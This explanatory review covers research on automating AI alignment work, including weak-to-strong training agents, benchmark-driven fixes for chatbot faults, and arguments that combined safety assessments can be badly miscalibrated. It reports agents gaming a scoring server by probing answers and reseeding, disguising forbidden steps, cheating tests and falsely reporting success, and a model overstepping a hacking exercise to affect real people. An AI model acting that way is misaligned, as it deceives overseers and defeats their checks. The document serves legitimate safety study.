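To decide which ideas to try in a training run, some agents also build a test that takes even less compute. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports that models regularly did this, for example by testing a new parameter-update rule on made-up data before starting a training run. A good idea then has to work on the made-up data, then in a short run, and then in a large model. An idea that helps only late in training, as method A helps only at large sizes, will probably be rejected early, and nobody will find out that it was good.

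### What AI annotators do to a conclusion

Social scientists increasingly have AI models label texts, for example by deciding whether a sentence in a party's manifesto is about the economy, and then run statistical tests on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors in the labels change the test results.

In one study, researchers collected 37 labelling tasks for which reliable labels already existed, mostly from people, and had 18 language models label the same texts with several wordings of the instructions. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the existing labels and once with each set of AI labels. The AI labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% with small ones. These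 averages give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect.

Mostly accurate labels can still produce a false finding. Suppose 30% of the sentences from each of two parties are about the economy, and a model labels 5,000 sentences from each. It labels every economic sentence correctly, but it also labels as economic 10% of the other sentences from the first party, which often quotes figures, and 5% of those from the second. The measured shares are therefore 37% and 33.5%. About 95% of the labels are correct, yet the p-value for this nonexistent difference is roughly 0.0002, and labelling more sentences would make it smaller.

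Errors that are equally common in both groups make real differences look smaller instead. If the model misses 15% of the economic sentences and wrongly includes 15% of the others, a true difference of 4 percentage points shrinks to 2.8. This may partly explain why missed effects were the most common mistake in the study, at 31% to 59% of real effects depending on model size.

The share of wrong conclusions varied by task, from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. Careful wording of the instructions made almost no difference. The best warning sign was a p-value close to 0.05, where the error rate approached 70%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a tiny change in the labels can flip a barely significant result, whoever made the labels. The 31% figure therefore overstates how often AI labels overturn a clear finding. The models tested are also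 old, with GPT-4o among the strongest.

For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant effect. This is the more worrying result for automated research, because an agent that rewords its instructions until the results "look right" could produce a false positive by accident.

Using 100 human labels and no AI labels kept the false positive rate to around 10%, while mixing human and AI labels without a correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%. Correcting the AI labels with a checked sample also brought false positives down to the intended rate, but it increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

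The same problem can affect an AI grader that scores a model's honesty. If the grader tends to rate cautious-sounding answers as more honest, a new training method that makes answers sound more cautious will raise the score even if the model lies as often as before.

### A weak teacher in place of people

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One open question is how people could train a system that is better than they are at a task. Researchers can't yet test this directly, so they have a small, weak model teach a stronger one and check whether the stronger model can avoid repeating its teacher's mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to research agents.

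The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it is trained on correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher gets 60%, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student with the same accuracy as its teacher scores 0.

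The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, the student would be 64.6% accurate with the people's best method and 79.4% accurate with the agents'. The gap is striking, even though the agents spent many more hours on the problem and could invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones.

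The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR. This let them work out some of the answers by changing one prediction at a time. In a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 points, each additional correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005, so the score shows whether the change was right. Agents also trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored highest by luck, and used it to train the next generation.

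On two other tasks, agents bypassed the teacher. In mathematics, one noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

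Wen and colleagues set aside questions that were harder or came from different sources, to catch methods that worked only on familiar data. But some of the shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on these questions, because the same pattern appeared in them. The researchers concluded that ideas from such agents need testing on entirely new datasets.

They did this for two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task, retuning only the settings. One reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in programming, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

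The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues list it with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial may be weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect they extracted the model's opinions too crudely, and a better attempt might well succeed.

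In this study a tiny model stands in for people, and a small one stands in for a system more capable than people. The new datasets tested the methods on other tasks, and the Sonnet trial tested them on a larger model, with mixed results. Neither could show whether a tiny model's mistakes resemble those people would make as teachers. Calculating the PGR also requires correct answers, which the overseers of a more capable system would often lack. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

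### Public benchmarks in place of real behaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers ten faults that a deployed chatbot could plausibly have, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads).

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model. Every method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks, without seeing the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

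(score − score before training) / (perfect score − score before training)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the combined score zero.

| What matters | What stood in for it | What checked the substitute |
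|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with real users | Three to five public benchmarks per fault | A benchmark hidden from the agents, and Petri, in which an AI auditor talks to the model and tries to provoke the fault |
| Large models | Models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | The same methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large |
| General usefulness | Tests of knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions | Nothing further in the main experiments |
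| Human judgement | AI graders on some benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as auditor and judge in Petri | Researchers read about 25 questions and 25 answers per benchmark |

The best methods' share of the possible improvement ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), and was 82% for deception. The top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The agents' methods scored as safer on Petri in almost every comparison, including on the larger models. The Petri results are the best evidence in the study because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

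Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts.

### How far the checks reach

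A separate experiment shows why the agents needed several benchmarks. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same fault. The method also scored 69.4% on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study kept hidden for prompt injection, so testing on InjecAgent alone would not have revealed that the method was narrow.

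The audits suggest that higher benchmark scores eventually stop bringing better audit results. For deception, which Petri scores from 1 (safe) to 10, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. A method near the bottom had slightly improved the benchmark scores but scored 8.1 for deception, worse than the untrained model. Results for prompt injection levelled off in a similar way. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two faults, and they don't rule out slow further gains near the top of the ranking.

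The check on general usefulness was weak. It rejected a method only if the 95% interval for the trained model lay entirely below the interval for the untrained one. With 200 test prompts and a score of around 70%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a drop of about 12 points can pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them they fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance. But if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the training very probably did some damage.

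A model can also look safe by refusing to help. In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The improved model was not allowed to refuse harmless requests more often than the original did. The best method that passed the researchers' checks scored 21.6%. Another scored 48.0% but broke the refusal rule, as did 69 of the 73 methods that the checks rejected. Without that rule, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much better safety score.

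That experiment used Petri as the score to improve, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The same is true of the study's most ambitious result, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model achieved 65% of the possible improvement on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on this audit, while Anthropic's training had broader aims, so the two versions may differ more than these figures suggest.

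A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments, and none of these became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden step. The true number could be higher, and Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

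The paper lists other limits too. It didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. Agents also have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, but the longest conversations in the main audits had five turns.

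## Can automated alignment research be trusted? The argument and the replies

In Anthropic's experiments, people chose the scores that the agents tried to improve and decided what the results meant. A company has to combine many such results to judge whether its next model is safe, and agents may increasingly do that too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this judgement could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

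### The assessment that the research has to produce

Under the plan, people hand over alignment research to AI agents in stages. They first establish that a research agent isn't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden aim. That agent then works with human researchers on the next, more capable one. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research to estimate the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which helps to assess its successor, and people do less of the work each time.

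The risk estimate has to be both low and calibrated. If a company estimates a 1% risk of scheming for each of many agents, about 1 in 100 of them should turn out to be scheming. The assessments also build on one another. If the company wrongly clears one agent, the evidence about the next comes partly from an agent that may try to corrupt it.

One could object that a company doesn't need to know whether an agent is scheming if the agent can't do much damage. Anthropic reasons partly this way in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. Some concern whether the models have dangerous tendencies, while others concern whether they could act on them covertly and whether safeguards would limit the harm. The objection is a good one for current models, because it's easier to measure what a model can do than what it would choose to do. It weakens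 as models become more capable, and the plan is about models far more capable than today's.

### Judgements that people make badly

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. People may still do a fuzzy task reliably, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus. But when human judgement on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, people can't mark the work properly or teach an agent to do it by rewarding the answers they like.

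Two of these tasks matter most for a safety assessment. The first is deciding what to conclude about alignment from a proxy measure. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so researchers instead test its honesty, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or experiment on weaker models. They then judge how much they can infer from the results about the situation they care about. The second task is combining results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

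Cotra (2026) supports the first point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

A sceptic might reply that agents' work is mostly crisp, since it consists of writing code and running experiments. But these tasks involve many small judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situations, and how to read an ambiguous conversation. Any later assessment of how much the search proves depends on all of those choices.

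### Five studies and one assumption

To illustrate the second task, suppose the odds that a model is misaligned are even before any research. The model then passes a study that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes a quarter of the time. This cuts the odds of misalignment from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 20%. Passing five such studies, if they are independent, cuts the odds by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024, and the probability falls to about 0.1%.

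Now suppose that all five studies assume the model can't tell a test from real use. If that is false, a misaligned model behaves well whenever it notices a test, and passes all five. Let q be the probability that the assumption is false, and let x be the chance that a misaligned model passes one study when the assumption is true. A misaligned model then passes all n studies with probability

q + (1 − q)xⁿ

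The table shows what five studies achieve. In every row, x is set so that one study alone still cuts the odds fourfold.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Five studies cut the odds by | Probability of misalignment afterwards | Limit with any number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 0.1% | None |
| 1% | 92 | 1.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| 25% | 4 | 20% | 4 |

In the last row, everything depends on the assumption, so the second to fifth studies add nothing. In the row above, agents could write fifty more studies of the same kind and the probability would stay at 9%. One study that tested the assumption and reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would lower the probability to about 1%.

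Each of the five studies is free of mistakes, but multiplying their results together introduces an error that checking the studies one at a time can't find. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all accept the same theory of how AI agents behave, the "persona selection model". Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is much lower than it is.

Checking pairs of studies for correlated errors can miss correlations among larger groups. In a contrived case, each of three studies has an even chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both wrong or both right. The errors in any two are independent, yet all three studies are wrong a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all the errors were independent. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training,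 every study that relied on this being impossible fails at the same time.

Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks for this. These are diagrams that record which claims depend on which assumptions and with what probability. One would help in the example, provided someone had thought of the assumption and could estimate q. An assessor who guessed that q was 1% when it was 10% would still understate the final probability more than eightfold.

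Relying on fewer studies would simplify the problem, and a single decisive experiment would remove it, though nobody has one. A company could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

### Are the errors of agents harder to find?

If people judge some tasks badly, agents that learn from those judgements will make mistakes on them, and the same people will tend to miss the mistakes in review. Bowkis and colleagues cite false but convincing proofs and oversold results as evidence that models already make errors in complex research. They also cite impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures support the argument less than they seem to, because it is about honest mistakes, not cheating or lying. The plasma paper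 with the wrong denominator is a better example.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also make undetected errors, but they give five reasons why agents' errors should be harder to find. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

The best-supported reason is that agents' work is more correlated, since copies of a model share their training and therefore many of their errors. For example, the nine AI judges were only about as informative as two independent ones. The volume of research is also already a problem. Reviewers with more work have less time for each piece, and a shared assumption is harder to notice in an assessment that draws on thousands of studies.

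The third reason is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes that people notice. This is like over-optimising against a reward model, except that the imperfect judge is a human reviewer. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiments that demonstrated it used chatbot answers, and the effect may be weaker or stronger in research.

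Fourth, agents may make alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Most of the agent errors that researchers have documented are ordinary, such as a leaked answer or a missing boundary condition. This is only weak evidence against this reason, because people mostly document the errors they can recognise.

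The last reason, which is speculative, is that the case for trusting a superintelligent system may rest on arguments no person can follow. A proof checker like Lean wouldn't help, because there is no precise statement of "this model will behave well" to prove.

Researchers can also experiment on agents, an advantage that the five reasons leave out. Luo and colleagues did this by reversing test scores, and Gunsilius and colleagues by replaying agents on parts of the data. Researchers can't return a human scientist to an earlier point and change one fact. So an agent's biases may be easier to measure than a person's, at least where researchers know what a biased choice would look like.

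This advantage shrinks if agents also invent the measures. People devised "performance gap recovered", the measure that Anthropic's agents tried to raise. If an agent devises the next measure and it is subtly flawed, every later study that optimises for it will have the same flaw.

### Would smaller failures give a warning?

Scientists have often made errors of judgement and later corrected them. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing corrects most errors in fields like physics. It works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think it could fail altogether for alignment, because a company might not discover that its assessment was too optimistic until the AI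 it had deployed did something catastrophic.

The natural objection is that lesser failures will come before a catastrophe and prompt developers to correct their errors, and there is evidence for this from 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Cotra reports that, after a wave of such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety.

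But a warning helps only if someone finds it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. An AI agent helped search about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic announced three incidents in July. In August, while gathering files for METR, which evaluates AI agents, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found no others as serious.

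This is a modest silent error in safety research that an AI agent had helped carry out. Anthropic corrected it within weeks. It came to light because an outside organisation was going to look at the raw material.

The models in these incidents also made little effort to hide what they were doing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or deceive in obvious ways. A more capable model might do neither. Small failures are therefore good evidence that today's assessments can improve, but weaker evidence that the most dangerous failures will come with warning signs.

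### Where the comparison with simulation breaks down

Many of the remedies in computational science depend on having a reference calculation to compare with, so they don't all carry over to alignment.

The methods for verifying other automated research apply almost unchanged to alignment research. Rerunning code, tracing numbers to their source and testing on new questions matter as much for a study of deception as for a study of batteries, and agents can do much of this with few resources.

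Alignment research is difficult to validate. Prediction-powered inference needs true answers for a random sample of cases, and Ma and Zhao's audit needs a reference calculation for each winner. Researchers have no true answers about how a model behaves in untested high-stakes situations, and no list of those situations to sample from at random. Three thousand test conversations with no bad conduct suggest that the rate of bad conduct is below about 1 in 1,000, but only in similar conversations.

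Researchers can make a partial substitute by training a model to have a hidden flaw and then checking whether their tests detect it. They know the true answer, so they can measure how often the tests fail. But like a surrogate's held-out test, this can miss part of the error, because a flaw planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

Physicists who study supercooled water or the early universe also lack the measurements that would settle some of their questions, but they can wait for the data. A company has to decide whether to deploy a model before anyone has seen how it behaves in the situations that matter most.

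### An assessment that outsiders checked

Anthropic's August report is a practical example of combining this sort of evidence. The company rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report.

Anthropic gives four reasons to think its models are unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many situations: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models had, and the results of its alignment tests. These reasons probably aren't independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have revealed a problem, and the latest tests may miss similar problems. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests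 more often than it believes. If so, both the experience with earlier models and the latest test results would be weaker evidence, as in the example of the five studies.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

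That last doubt is the most serious. Suppose a method returns the verdict "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The verdict then cuts the odds of a high risk by a factor of only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60), however many pages of evidence support it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was also about how sensitive the alignment tests were.

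Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto it, though the company removed nothing. Like the AI referees that read papers without their code, they couldn't have found a gap in the underlying transcripts. The internal version was still more informative than the public one, with examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

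METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with the extra access, researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put the redacted evidence together, and much of it had several plausible readings. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

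These cases support the claim that people find such judgements hard. They don't show that AI would do worse, because a company and its staff were responsible for the assessment. However, Anthropic also asked Claude to review the misalignment assessment, and Claude is hardly an independent reviewer because it belongs to the same family as the models being assessed.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

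The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already examined the problem in an April 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He distinguishes evaluating research by its output, such as by reading the argument or repeating the experiment, from evaluating it by the process that produced it. People often rely on process, as when a patient who can't interpret a scan trusts a radiologist with good training and a good record.

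Carlsmith's distinction gives more reason for hope than the argument alone does. Even if nobody can tell whether a particular safety assessment is right, people might learn that a certain kind of agent, trained and checked in a certain way, usually gets such assessments right. He is also more optimistic about experimental work, which scientists have long practice in evaluating, than about conceptual arguments. He suggests using automated experiments to get better at evaluating those arguments.

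However, a good record has to come from cases with known answers. A radiologist has such a record because surgery and later scans showed which patients were ill. An agent could build one on benchmarks and finished research projects, but someone would still have to judge whether the agent would be as reliable in cases where the answer never comes or comes too late.

Anthropic's experiments suggest a more practical reply, which is to start with problems that have an objective score. The score gives agents a definite target and lets people see quickly whether a method works. Training a strong model with a weak teacher is an attractive first problem partly because a solution might help train agents on tasks that people can't judge well, including the fuzzy ones.

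That is a good case for automating this part of the work now, and the agents' results were impressive. But the case doesn't answer the argument about overall assessments. The researchers could recognise the agents' tricks because they knew the correct answers. They also had to decide for themselves what a high score on a small model implies about a large one, and no score exists for that decision.

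Another reply is that alignment research by people has the same flaws, so perhaps agents only have to do better than people do. People also share assumptions, favour results they like and combine evidence badly, and their errors can last. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* revealed that the company had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, and had retroactively changed its rating for chemical and biological risks.

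The reply is right that a fair comparison needs a human baseline, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could contain more errors than human research. But it is enough for agents to do better than people only if the company would otherwise deploy the same model based on human research. If neither people nor agents can produce a trustworthy assessment, the company could instead wait, or deploy the model with tighter limits on what it can do.

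### Teaching agents to make the judgements

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn to do the hard fuzzy tasks well. They see two possible ways to achieve this, each with an unsolved problem.

The first is generalisation. Developers train an agent on a task that people can mark, and hope that the skill carries over to one that people can't. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest. The agent could practise by predicting the known results of existing honesty tests, which might teach it what makes models behave as they do. But if the grader in those tests mistakes cautious wording for honesty, the agent will learn to predict cautious wording. Its experiments may then measure cautious wording too, and this error won't lower its training score.

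Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will produce good judgement on other tasks. One reason to think so is that models write well, even though good writing has no formal definition. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can recognise good writing when they see it, so developers could train for it directly. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where people's reactions are misleading. To know whether a skill has carried over, researchers would need either a theory that reliably predicts generalisation or a way to mark the real task, which they lacked in the first place.

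The second way is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise work too hard for them to judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until they narrow the dispute to a single deciding point, and a person judges only that point. Debate suits deductive arguments, in which one false step makes the whole argument fail.

Debate suits a safety assessment less well. In the example of the five studies, a critic could not point to a false step, because every study was sound. The critic would have to argue that the shared assumption had a 10% chance of being false rather than 1%, and the judge would have to decide who was right. Breaking the question up still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider how often that happens in alignment research an open question. They also find that existing methods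 have no satisfactory way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Their criticism carries some weight because Irving helped propose debate in 2018.

Both approaches could at least be tested on problems whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer but the judges in the experiment can't, or research projects that finished after the model's training data ended. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which researchers graded an agent's attempt at their own unpublished question, are similar to the second idea. Such tests could show whether a method improves people's judgement of difficult research, but not whether it still works when the agent is more capable than any expert.

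Another proposal is for an agent to replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Researchers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer correlations to track. But if the original research all rests on one false assumption, the new studies could reproduce its conclusions perfectly and score highly.

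They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would measure how much a review process misses. But the agent can only plant errors it recognizes as errors, so the exercise would leave out mistakes that both the agent and the reviewers believe are correct.
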